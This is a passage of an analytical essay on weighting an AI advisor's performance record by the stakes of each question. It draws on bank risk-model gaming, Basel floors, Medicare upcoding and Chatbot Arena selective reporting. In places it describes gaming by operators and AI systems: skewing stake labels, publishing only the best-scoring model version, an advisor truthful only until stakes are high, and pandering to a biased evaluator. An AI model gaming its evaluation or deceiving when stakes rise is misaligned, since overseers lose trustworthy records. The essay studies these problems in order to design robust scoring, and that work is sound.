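This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because the banks charged higher interest rates on loans under the new approach than on their other loans. They seem to have recognized risks that their reported estimates left out. Banks that were short of capital also understated risk the most, and they had the most to gain from doing so.

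The estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach, so a supervisor looking for sudden cuts would have found none. But in 2009, the estimates for loans made in the year after the 2007 reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the banks may have kept to their approved models but left out unfavourable information that was a matter of judgement, such as doubts about a company's management.

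The same could happen with stake labels. An operator could use an approved labelling model but influence its labels by summarizing each conversation before the model reads it. If the summaries tended to omit a user's age or other illnesses, the labels would be too low, and checking only the model would not reveal the problem because nobody had altered it.

An operator might also leave evidence comparable to the banks' interest rates. Suppose it labels a group of health questions mild but routinely sends them to its most expensive model and adds the number of an emergency line. It would then be treating the questions as more serious than it labeled them.

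#### Several banks, one loan

Another way to separate bias from error is to compare several parties' judgments of the same thing. Large American loans often come from a group of banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013.

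Banks with less capital reported lower risks than banks with more capital. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third. It was greatest for large loans, risky borrowers and privately owned companies, which outsiders know less about.

Plosser and Santos found that a bank's risk estimates tended to be lower when it had less capital, even when they compared each bank with itself over time. They made this comparison to test whether banks with little capital were simply less cautious. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates contained less of what the banks knew. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same conclusions.

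Much of the disagreement between banks may still be honest. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also studied shared loans at nine large American banks. The banks' estimates of the chance of default varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Many more differed consistently from the median in how much they expected to lose if a borrower defaulted.

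Comparing labellers would be easier than comparing banks, because anyone can give the same question to five labellers, while banks can be compared only on loans they already share. A labeller whose labels are consistently low on the questions where low labels help the operator would be a stronger sign of bias than a wide spread of labels, which would not show bias by itself.

Plosser and Santos warn that such comparisons can also change what banks report, because a bank may report what it thinks the others will say instead of its own estimate. Labellers rewarded for agreeing with one another would have the same incentive, and their agreement could then hide an error they all share.

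### A penalty that arrives too late

Trading losses reveal a bad estimate sooner than loan defaults do. Banks report their value at risk, here the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators set the capital requirement by multiplying a version of this figure by at least three. The multiplier rises if losses exceed the reported figure on five or more days in a year, and it reaches four at ten days.

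*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly observations of large American, Canadian and European financial institutions from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, accurate figures would have produced an average of 0.63 breaches. The actual average was 0.54, so the banks looked slightly cautious.

That average combined very different periods. Banks averaged 0.09 breaches per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. After controlling for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks, the analysis found that a bank whose equity capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The link was stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

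A bank's model might also happen to fail just as its capital falls. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just below and just above the threshold of five breaches. Banks above it had already incurred many of the costs of closer supervision, so further breaches cost them less. They had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply at exactly that point.

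The test is also less reliable than it looks. Suppose a year has 252 trading days and each day's result is independent. A bank with perfectly accurate figures has about an 11 percent chance of five or more breaches. A bank that understates its risk, and so has breaches twice as often as it should, has a 43 percent chance of staying below five. Even if the regulator catches that bank, the penalty comes after the bank has gotten by with less capital when raising it was most expensive.

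An operator preparing to launch a product may make a similar calculation. A flattering record helps immediately, while a correction to the operator's stake labels might come a year later. The operator would also face a weaker test than a bank does, because there is no daily figure for the harm a wrong answer could have caused. The labels could look accurate over several years, as the banks' average of 0.54 did, and still be badly wrong in the months before a launch.

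### The output floor

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to improve the models and to limit how much banks could gain from them. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, describe a European Central Bank review from 2016 to 2021 that produced more than 5,000 findings. The review raised banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12 percent for the models reviewed, but large differences between banks remained.

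The final Basel III agreement of 2017 added an output floor. A bank must use whichever is higher, the total from its approved methods or 72.5 percent of the total it would get using only the regulator's standard weights:

risk-weighted assets = max(bank's own total, 0.725 × standard total)

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as 76, while the standard method gives 140. The bank must use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, which is 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, it therefore needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08.

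In the European Union, the floor has applied since 2025, but at a lower level that rises each year. For the same bank, Arnal and Lannoo's timetable implies these totals:

| Year | Floor as a share of the standard total | Total the bank must use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 percent | 76 |
| 2026 | 55 percent | 77 |
| 2027 | 60 percent | 84 |
| 2028 | 65 percent | 91 |
| 2029 | 70 percent | 98 |
| From 2030 | 72.5 percent | 101.5 |

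The floor therefore barely affects this bank in 2026. Even after 2030, some types of loan may receive easier treatment until the end of 2032, with a possible extension to 2036.

Other countries are further behind. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to apply most of them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) reports that the floor should be fully in force there by 2030. The United States instead proposed in March 2026 to remove most internal models for credit and operational risk, which would leave much less for a floor to limit. The proposal would keep models for trading risk, but Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that it has no output floor for that business. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports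 that Michelle Bowman, a senior Federal Reserve official, told Congress on 1 December to expect a final vote by the end of the year.

The European floor could still change before it takes full effect. Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that the French bank regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting relief for banks. Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that a senior French official argues repairs to the models have already dealt with the differences between banks. Arnal and Lannoo disagree because material differences persisted even after the European Central Bank's intensive review.

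The floor limits understatement but doesn't prevent it. If the example bank's honest total is 120, it can still save capital by reporting 101.5. If its loans are safe enough for a total of 76, the full floor makes it hold capital for risks it doesn't have. Any reported figure below 101.5 then leads to the same capital requirement, so the bank has less reason to measure its risks carefully.

#### A floor for stake labels

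Copying the output floor directly wouldn't work for an advisor's record. The floor applies to the total, and a bank gains when its total falls, but an operator can gain by moving weight between questions while the total stays the same.

Suppose an independent labeller rates two questions severe, with a weight of 24 each, and eight questions mild, with a weight of 1 each. The advisor's loss is 0.60 on one severe question and 0.05 on every other question. The weights add up to 56 and give a record of 0.286. If the operator instead labels the question with the 0.60 loss mild and one of the mild questions severe, the record improves to 0.060. The weights still add up to 56, so they pass any minimum total that the labeller's weights pass.

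A floor on each question's weight would help more. The failed question would have to keep a weight of at least 17.4, which is 72.5 percent of its independent weight. If the operator could still raise the mild question to 24, the record would be 0.182. If the rules also stopped the operator from raising any weight above the independent one, the record would be 0.244, much closer to 0.286. Limits in both directions are therefore necessary, but they require an independent label for every question, and a scorer who had those labels could simply use them. Limits would make most sense if the independent labels were easy to produce but crude, as the standard risk weights are.

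Behn and colleagues consider whether some banks did something similar to this swap. Understating low risks reduces required capital more than overstating high risks increases it, so a bank could choose a model that was too optimistic about safe borrowers and too pessimistic about risky ones. Its capital requirement would fall, but its average estimate would be correct, so comparing averages would not reveal the bias. This can explain only part of the German results, since the banks' estimates were also too low on average, but it is a closer parallel to stake labels than simple understatement is.

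### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

American health insurance creates the opposite incentive. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, lets them choose a private plan (known as Medicare Advantage) instead of the traditional public one. The government pays private insurers more for people with costly illnesses, because otherwise insurers would try to attract only healthy people. It measures illness with a risk score based on diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2014) note in *Upcoding or Selection?* that the insurers themselves report those diagnoses, so an insurer that reports more of them receives more money.

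Comparing scores between private and public plans can't show how much this matters, because people who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who don't. Geruso and Layton developed a method to separate such differences from extra diagnoses. The average score of everybody in a county shows how this is possible. Suppose the average would be 1.00 if everybody had the public plan, and private insurers record 10 percent more illness for the same person. The average is then 1.02 if a typical fifth of the county has private insurance, and 1.04 if two fifths do. People moving between plans can't raise the average by themselves, since their health is the same in either plan.

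Geruso and Layton (2020) found in *Upcoding* that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They estimate that this cost the public billions of dollars. Scores were highest at the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned ones, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015).

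Some of the extra diagnoses are probably real. Diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare, so those doctors have little financial reason to list every condition. If a private insurer records a patient's diabetes and traditional Medicare would have missed it, the score rises without any false report. The 6 to 16 percent is the difference between two ways of recording the same people, so it doesn't show what share of the extra diagnoses is false.

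Stake labels could rise for equally innocent reasons. Suppose two people who take the same blood thinner ask different advisors whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Only one advisor asks about other medicines and learns about the blood thinner. A labeller who reads the conversations may call that user's question severe and the other user's mild. If both advisors then make the same mistake, the careful one gets the worse record. It would be fairer to label both questions by the users' actual circumstances, if the labeller can discover them.

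Geruso suggested that the formula for paying insurers should give less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. This would reduce the reward for exaggeration, but it would also underpay insurers for people who really have those conditions, giving them a reason to avoid those people. A scorer could likewise rely less on details that an operator can easily influence, such as a summary of how worried the user seemed, and more on details anyone can verify, such as the name of a medicine. The labels would be harder to manipulate but would miss some serious questions that users describe casually.

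### Choosing which AI results to publish

The closest AI example concerns the choice of results rather than their weights. Chatbot Arena became one of the most popular public rankings of language models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one, and that these choices determine each model's score. The developer doesn't choose the prompts or the winners, so this scheme seems hard to influence.

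*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of developers could test several versions of a model privately and submit only their preferred version's score to the ranking. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

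Part of the gain from private testing can be legitimate. The best of ten different versions may really be a better model, and developers have good reason to test before a release. To see whether luck also helped, the researchers entered their own private versions in the real ranking. They found that submitting several could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

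Luck can improve an advisor's record in the same way. Suppose an operator has ten identical advisors, each answering a different set of 100 questions with an honest probability of 0.9. The expected record is 0.09, but the best of the ten will average about 0.055. If the operator publishes only that record, the advisor appears to have improved by more than a third, although it hasn't changed. Uneven consequence weights make this worse by reducing the effective number of questions.

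Fair stake labels wouldn't prevent this kind of selection, since it could happen even if every published answer had the right weight. An outsider would need to know how many versions the operator tested and how each one performed. That should be easier to find out than a question's true stakes if the tests run on someone else's system, as they did on Chatbot Arena.

### What an outsider could check

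Stake labels are harder to test against events than any of the banks' figures. A borrower either defaults within a year or doesn't, and a day's trading loss either exceeds the reported figure or doesn't. But a stake label describes the harm a wrong answer could cause, and that harm never happens if the answer was right or the user ignored it.

Even bank supervisors struggled to check risk estimates, though loan defaults are clearer outcomes than harm from advice. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors examined models one at a time, with far fewer loans than the researchers had. In the group of loans that looked safest, the average reported chance of default was 0.06 percent and the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Even at the actual rate, a portfolio of 100 loans would have a 59 percent chance of no defaults in a year, assuming the loans were independent. Serious harm from advice is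 probably rarer than default in many categories, and users often won't report it.

But some checks on stake labels would be easier. An outsider who can read the questions can relabel them within days, without waiting for harm. The German study also suggests an experiment in which an auditor randomly divides questions into two groups and tells the operator which group's labels will count towards the published record. If the operator calls 20 percent of questions severe when the labels don't count and 15 percent when they do, the difference would be proportionally about as large as the one at the German banks. About 900 questions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance.

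This test has two weaknesses. An operator that knows about the comparison could label both groups the same way, whereas the German banks were filing their ordinary reports. An operator could also swap labels while keeping the share of severe questions at 20 percent in both groups. To detect the swap, the auditor would have to check whether the labels that count are lower specifically on the questions where the advisor's losses are large.

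## Who should set the weights, and by what procedure

An auditor who relabels an operator's questions needs a standard for judging how serious each question is, and somebody has to choose that standard. The parties who know most about the questions tend to gain most from skewed labels, while those with the best claim to choose the standard often know little about the risks.

### Seven candidates

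The person asking knows things nobody else does, such as whether they plan to climb a ridge on Saturday or what other medicines they take. They also gain nothing from making the advisor's record look good. But if a high weight got them a slower and more careful answer, nearly everyone would claim an emergency. Askers can also miss the danger, like the person who mentions a headache without suspecting a stroke. Their right to decide is strongest when the harm would fall only on them, and it is weak for the landlord with the old boiler, whose tenants would breathe the carbon monoxide.

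The operator sees millions of conversations and what people asked next, so it knows more about ordinary use than any outsider. It also gains the most when questions its advisor answered badly get low weights. The operator can choose the weights it trains on because it owns the advisor, but ownership gives nobody else a reason to accept those weights in a performance record it uses to win customers.

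Experts know what a wrong answer can lead to. The specialists in NOHARM rated harm before anyone had scored a system, so they couldn't favour one. A panel that the operator hires may still want to be hired again, and specialists may overrate the dangers they treat every day. Their expertise also covers only part of the job. A cardiologist can estimate how often a missed symptom leads to a heart attack, but has no special standing to say how many ruined holidays are as bad as one heart attack. NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24 involve a similar judgement about how many lesser harms are as bad as one greater harm.

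The people a decision affects know what its harms are like to live with, and they have the strongest moral claim to set the weights because they will bear those harms. But they may disagree with one another, as when residents of a town below a dam want missed floods to count heavily, while farmers who lose water whenever the dam's managers lower the reservoir want false alarms to. Whoever picks the participants can bias the labels, so choosing participants by lot from everyone affected is safer than inviting volunteers.

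A regulator can compel several operators to hand over data, and it answers to an elected government. The public will probably blame it more for missing a disaster than for discouraging useful advice, so it has a reason to set weights too high for harms that make the news.

An insurer that pays for an advisor's errors loses money if it underestimates them, so its incentives are better than the operator's. But it counts only the losses it has to pay for. If a policy pays at most $1 million per claim, the insurer counts a $50 million loss the same as a $1 million loss. It also counts harm to someone who can't prove a claim as zero. The insurer may also exaggerate the risks when it negotiates the premium, and its authority comes from a contract that the injured people didn't sign.

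A separate AI model can label questions as cheaply as the advisor answers them. It has no money at stake, but its maker may be the operator or one of the operator's rivals. It may also miss the same things the advisor misses. It has no authority to decide how bad a harm is, so it can only apply a standard that people have chosen.

Given these strengths, experts could estimate the harms, while the people affected and the regulator decide how one harm compares with another. A model could then apply the result to large numbers of questions.

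### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets the provider of a system judge the stakes itself, within limits. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but Article 6(3) allows a provider to decide that its own system isn't high-risk even though the use is on the list. As the law firm Paul Weiss explains, the system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must also meet one of four conditions:

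- It performs only a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment on the list.

The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can reclassify the system if they find the provider was wrong.

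The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the registration duty. According to another law firm, Cooley, the legislators refused and only simplified the procedure. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In late 2026, providers can therefore work out whether they qualify for an exemption from these duties, but the duties don't apply yet, so there is little experience of how honestly providers will use the exemption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

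The Commission's draft guidelines address some of the ways an operator could shape stake labels. They treat a system that carries out a task in several steps as a whole, so a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by pointing to harmless parts. A provider also can't avoid it by forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service if the marketing or documentation makes those uses foreseeable.

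The Act classifies systems by their intended use, which is too coarse for an advisor that answers questions about both parcels and drugs. The Act's register would be more useful to copy. If an operator had to publish every type of question it treats as minor and give its reasons, outsiders could challenge specific classifications.

### Can an advisor leave consequences to others?

If someone else sets the weights, the advisor may seem free to ignore consequences and just report the facts. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar idea since the 1950s.

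Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid judging consequences. Evidence never proves a claim completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasts the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Suppose wrongly releasing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, while wrongly shipping the buckles is only 4 times as bad as wrongly scrapping them. Minimizing expected harm then requires 99.9 percent confidence for the drug and 80 percent for the buckles.

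Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide, rather than accept or reject claims themselves. In Jeffrey's example, a physician wants to give a polio vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give the same vaccine to a pet monkey. A 99 percent chance that the batch contains no active virus may be enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist accepts the claim that the batch is virus-free, the physician gets the wrong advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the veterinarian does. Using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for every less serious decision. If the scientist reports the 99 percent probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply the standard that fits their decision.

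Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 99 percent, a scientist must accept the claim that the probability is 99 percent, and so must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that claim either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. He also conceded that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, which might not exist, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

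Proper scoring rules weaken Rudner's objection for an AI advisor. An advisor can report 0.99 because it has no better number, without treating the matter as settled. The scorer will compare the report with the outcome, and a weight fixed in advance doesn't change which report is best.

Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats different doses of the chemical dioxin and examined slides of their livers for cancer. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling too many healthy could leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored review led to weaker water standards in Maine.

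The scientists could have reported how doubtful each slide was. Douglas replies that they would then have had to judge whether those estimates of doubt were good enough, which is Rudner's objection again. Some doubts are also hard to put a number on, such as how often death certificates are wrong about a rare cancer. Officials usually also need scientists to interpret the data, and interpretations depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Douglas therefore thinks it would do more harm than good for scientists to leave all thought about social consequences to outsiders. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for people who advise policy makers.

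An AI advisor makes choices like these when it decides which studies to trust, whether to ask about other medicines, and when to stop searching. It should take more care over a question about a drug interaction than over one about a parcel. But the probability it reports should be its real estimate. Suppose it believes the chance of a reaction is 2 percent but says 5 percent to be safe. A patient willing to accept a risk of up to 3 percent will then refuse a medicine that met their standard.

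An advisor therefore has to consider consequences while it works, but it doesn't have to set the weights in its own record. Douglas's argument against leaving these judgments to outsiders is strongest for research in progress, where outsiders would have to follow every small choice. A labeller only needs to understand the question and the situation behind it.

Jeffrey's argument also applies to the record. A parent and a veterinarian may disagree about how much worse a severe error is than a mild one, and no single set of ratios suits both. The scorer can publish the average loss for each stake label and let readers choose the ratios. But readers still depend on whoever assigned the labels. A question on the border between moderate and severe raises the same problem as a doubtful slide.

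### An investor's weights and a platform's weights

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investment advisors, gives one example of this choice in practice. It had language models advise simulated investors, using real Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. It scored each advisor on the investors' results, the quality of its messages and its business value to the platform. Business value measures how often investors followed the advice, how long they stayed and how much money they brought in. An advisor that broke the compliance rules would have scored zero, but all passed.

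The standard weights are 70 percent for investors' results, 20 percent for business value and 10 percent for message quality. Gong and colleagues also tried investor-centred weights of 90, 0 and 10 percent and platform-centred weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent. DeepSeek V4 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second every time. The totals for five of the eight advisors, calculated from the published component scores, are:

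| Advisor | Investors' results | Business value | Message quality | Investor-centred total | Platform-centred total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 50.23 | 80.98 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.08 | 50.75 | 76.69 | 65.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.10 | 50.43 | 68.17 | 64.5 | 59.0 |
| Fixed personalized rules | 64.85 | 50.34 | 56.28 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.66 | 51.13 | 51.04 | 57.9 | 54.9 |

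The top two, DeepSeek and Claude, kept their ranks mainly because their scores were almost equal on the criteria whose weights changed. They differ by 0.01 points on investors' results and by 0.52 on business value, but by 4.29 on message quality, which had a weight of 10 percent in both schemes. At that weight, Claude would overtake DeepSeek only if business value had more than about 83 percent of the total weight.

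More extreme weights change the winner. Fin-R1, a model specialized in finance, ranks first if only business value counts. If only investors' results count, a set of fixed rules that adapts its guidance to the investor's profile beats every language model. Those rules stay ahead of DeepSeek as long as business value has no weight and message quality has less than about 3 percent. An investor who cares only about returns and risk might therefore reject all the models at the top of the ranking.

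Five of the authors work at the technology company Tencent, and their standard weights give a fifth of the score to the platform's commercial interests. A reader who objects can use the published component scores to recalculate the ranking. These weights apply to parts of a score, not to questions, so the example can't show how reweighting questions would change rankings.

### Keeping advice out of its own evaluation

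Separating the advisor from the labeller is also a question of incentives. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies advisors paid according to a later evaluation. Their advice is meant to influence the client's decision, but it shouldn't influence the label that determines their pay. For example, suppose a company asks several providers how to move its computer systems and picks the best plan. Hidden tests can later show whether the move worked. If the evaluator relies on the provider's own summary instead, the provider can influence its own grade.

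Della Penna defines leakage by comparing two labels while holding the decision fixed. One comes from the actual evaluation, and the other comes from a reference procedure that doesn't use the adviser's report as an input. Leakage, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any result, in any situation. If the reference procedure would pass a piece of work 50 percent of the time and the actual evaluator would pass it 60 percent, the leakage in that case is 0.1.

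Label sensitivity, written L, measures how strongly the payment depends on the label. If payments range from 0 to 1, L is at most 1. Della Penna proves that

honest advantage under the actual label ≥ honest advantage under the reference label − 2Lε

where the honest advantage is how much more an adviser expects to gain from honest advice than from a dishonest alternative. The factor of two appears because the evaluator may underpay honesty by up to Lε and overpay dishonesty by up to Lε.

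This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose an adviser scores 1 for predicting the label and 0 otherwise, and the reference procedure returns "yes" half the time. Both predictions score 0.5 on average. If the actual evaluator is biased and answers "yes" 60 percent of the time whatever the adviser reports, predicting "yes" scores 0.6 and predicting "no" scores 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is exactly 2Lε. The adviser gains it only by pandering to a known bias, without influencing anyone.

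The damage can also be much smaller than the bound. With a payment based on the Brier loss instead of the all-or-nothing payment, an adviser whose report moves the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gains only 0.01.

#### Why higher pay doesn't help

An adviser may also have an outside interest in the decision, such as winning the contract. Call the most it could gain this way D, and let m be the smallest advantage of honesty under the reference label, leaving out that interest. If the client multiplies all payments by c, the condition that guarantees honest advice is

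c × (m − 2Lε) > D

Suppose m = 0.3, L = 1 and D = 1. If leakage is 0.1, the bracket equals 0.1, so honesty is guaranteed once payments are more than ten times as large. If leakage is 0.2, the bracket is −0.1, and no payment is large enough to guarantee honesty. In the pandering example, raising payments tenfold would raise the gain from pandering from 0.2 to 2. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's other interests, but it also makes a captured evaluator more profitable.

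#### Random independent settlement

The client can reduce leakage by using the reference procedure for a random share of payments. If it does this with probability p, leakage falls from ε to (1 − p)ε. Honesty is guaranteed when p is greater than

1 − (m − D) / (2Lε)

or at any p if this is negative. With m = 0.3, L = 1, ε = 0.2 and no outside interest, the client has to use the reference procedure for more than a quarter of payments. An outside interest of 0.1 raises this to half. The draw must not depend on the report, because otherwise the adviser can save its dishonest answers for cases where a check is unlikely.

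#### From outcome labels to weights

Della Penna's theorems concern the label that determines an adviser's pay, such as whether a project succeeded. Extending them to consequence weights is an inference. The extension is most direct if the label includes both the outcome and the weight, and the operator's penalty is the total weighted loss. With weights from 1 to 24, L is then 24 instead of 1, so a leakage of 0.01 could reduce the advantage of honesty by up to 0.48 instead of 0.02. A record divides the weighted loss by the total weight, so the exact bound doesn't apply to it.

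The design seems to carry over. An answer may change what the user does, but it shouldn't change the weight of the question. A larger reward for a good record won't make up for a labeller who can be influenced. Even perfect separation doesn't make the labels correct or fair, as Della Penna acknowledges, and it doesn't prevent collusion.

### Testing a procedure

Suppose an independent scorer runs the record, experts and affected people set the standard, and a model applies it.

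The scorer should fix each label before the advisor answers, but that doesn't settle how to label follow-up questions, such as the tenant's question about filler for the cracked balcony. The labeller could read only the tenant's messages and give the follow-up the same stakes as the original problem. That would keep the filler question from being labelled minor, but a long conversation about one crack would then count many times.

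#### Splitting

To avoid that, the scorer can give each decision a fixed weight and divide it among the questions that serve it. This only partly works. In the house example, the record was 0.350 when the house counted as one grave question. If the six separate questions share its weight of 24 equally, the record is 0.100, because the bad answer about the foundations has only a sixth of the weight. If the labeller gives the foundations 14 and each of the other five questions 2, the record is 0.225.

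Some of this improvement is fair, since the advisor did answer five other questions well. The scorer, not the operator, should therefore decide where one question ends and another begins, and should do so before anyone knows the losses.

#### Blind labellers

The labeller shouldn't know which advisor will answer or see its replies. Hiding only the advisor's name isn't enough, since models in earlier experiments favoured their own answers even when they weren't told who wrote them. Withholding the replies is also safer than testing for leakage afterwards. Della Penna points out that such tests can detect leakage but can't establish that it is below a small level when many different labels are possible.

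Blinding has a drawback in cases like the blood-thinner example, where the labeller learns about the second medicine only if the advisor asks about it. The scorer could ask a sample of users a few standard questions before the advisor replies, but a user who has just answered a question about other medicines may then mention them to the advisor. Asking after the reply avoids this, but the reply may have changed what the user considers important.

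#### Refusals

The scorer can treat a refusal as if the advisor had answered with the general rate of the event. If that rate is r and the advisor's real estimate is p, refusing adds (r − p)² to the expected loss compared with answering honestly, so it never improves the expected score.

In the earlier example, declining two severe questions improved the record from 0.22 to 0.05. Under this rule, it improves only to 0.11 if the general rate on both questions is 50 percent. The advisor still scores better by declining than by answering badly, which seems right because its answers were worse than the general rate. The rule is lenient towards the advisor if users don't know the general rate.

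The advisor should refuse some requests, such as the burglar's question about an empty house. The panel should remove these requests from the record without knowing whether the advisor refused them.

#### Random relabelling

Once the model's labels are final, a public lottery can select some questions for a human panel to relabel, and the panel's labels replace the model's. If the panel costs $50 per question and the model 10 cents, relabelling a quarter of a 10,000-question record costs about $126,000 in total.

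The relabelled questions can also reveal bias. Suppose that ordinary disagreement puts the model's label below the panel's on 10 percent of questions. Among 40 questions on which the advisor had large losses, the scorer would expect about 4 labels to be too low. A count of 12 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 2,000 records, so it would be strong evidence that the labels were biased in the advisor's favour. The scorer could also use this check to detect swapped labels.

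The panel's members need incentives too. In one of Della Penna's examples, each adviser sees a clue that is right 80 percent of the time, and the group decides by majority. If payments range from 0 to 1 and depend on the group's decision and the true answer, an adviser can gain at most 0.32 from honesty when three advisers see each clue, and at most 0.026 when eleven do, because one vote rarely changes the result. If each adviser instead earns 1 for agreeing with the majority of the others who saw the same clue, the gain from honesty rises from 0.36 with three advisers to 0.58 with eleven. A scorer should therefore exclude each member's own vote from the majority used to judge it. This works less well if the members all make the same mistake, because they are then rewarded for agreeing on it.

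#### Caps

The scorer can also cap each question's share of the total weight. With a 5 percent cap, the effective number of questions is at least 20, since it can't be lower than one divided by the largest share. Unlike the bank output floor, this cap limits how much anyone can gain by changing a single label.

A cap on each question's share of the total weight can hide a serious failure. If the cap is 5 percent, a loss of 0.81 on a grave question adds only about 0.04 to the overall loss. The scorer should therefore list failures on capped questions separately. The people who set the ratios should also choose the cap, because that choice is a judgement about how far one grave failure should outweigh many small successes.

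#### Checks against real harm

Checking the labels against the harm that followed requires data from outside the operator, such as hospital records or insurance claims. An insurer may be more useful as a source of this data than as a labeller, because its claims records are evidence of harm, even though they miss uninsured harm.

Revising the standard after such checks gives the operator another way to influence it, by pressing for a change whenever the current labels hurt its record. Fixing the dates of revisions in advance would help. The scorer could also publish the record under both the old and the new labels for a while, so that readers don't mistake a change in the standard for an improvement in the advisor.

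### Published or hidden weights

Publishing the weights in advance lets the advisor see which answers will count most. This can be useful when an operator can double-check only one answer in ten, because it should check the gravest ones and accurate weights would help it find them. The danger is that the labeller may get a weight wrong. If the labeller rates the headache question as mild, the advisor learns that it can neglect the question that most needs checking without much penalty.

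Publishing the weights would also help an advisor like Sobel's enemy, which tells the truth until enough is at stake. But a capable advisor can already tell that a drug interaction matters more than a late parcel, so hiding the weights offers limited protection. Hiding them offers more protection against an advisor that would exploit borderline labels or unusual features of the standard.

Hiding the weights permanently has a larger drawback, because outsiders couldn't recalculate a record under different weights, as readers of Gong and colleagues can, or check whether someone had changed a label after a bad answer. The operator might still know the weights if it ran the labelling, so the secrecy would mainly keep them from its critics.

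A compromise is to publish the standard and the ratios in advance but keep each question's label secret until the conversation ends. When the labeller sets a label, the scorer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the label and a secret random number that doesn't reveal the label. Once the scorer releases the label and the number, anyone can recompute the code, and it won't match if someone has changed the label. Nobody should be able to predict which questions the lottery will pick for relabelling until the labels are final.

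The fingerprint proves only that the label stayed the same, so somebody still has to compare the label with the question. Many grave questions concern health, money or family trouble, and publishing them would expose the people who asked. The public could see losses and labels by category while an auditor reads the questions. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the operator shouldn't choose the auditor or decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.
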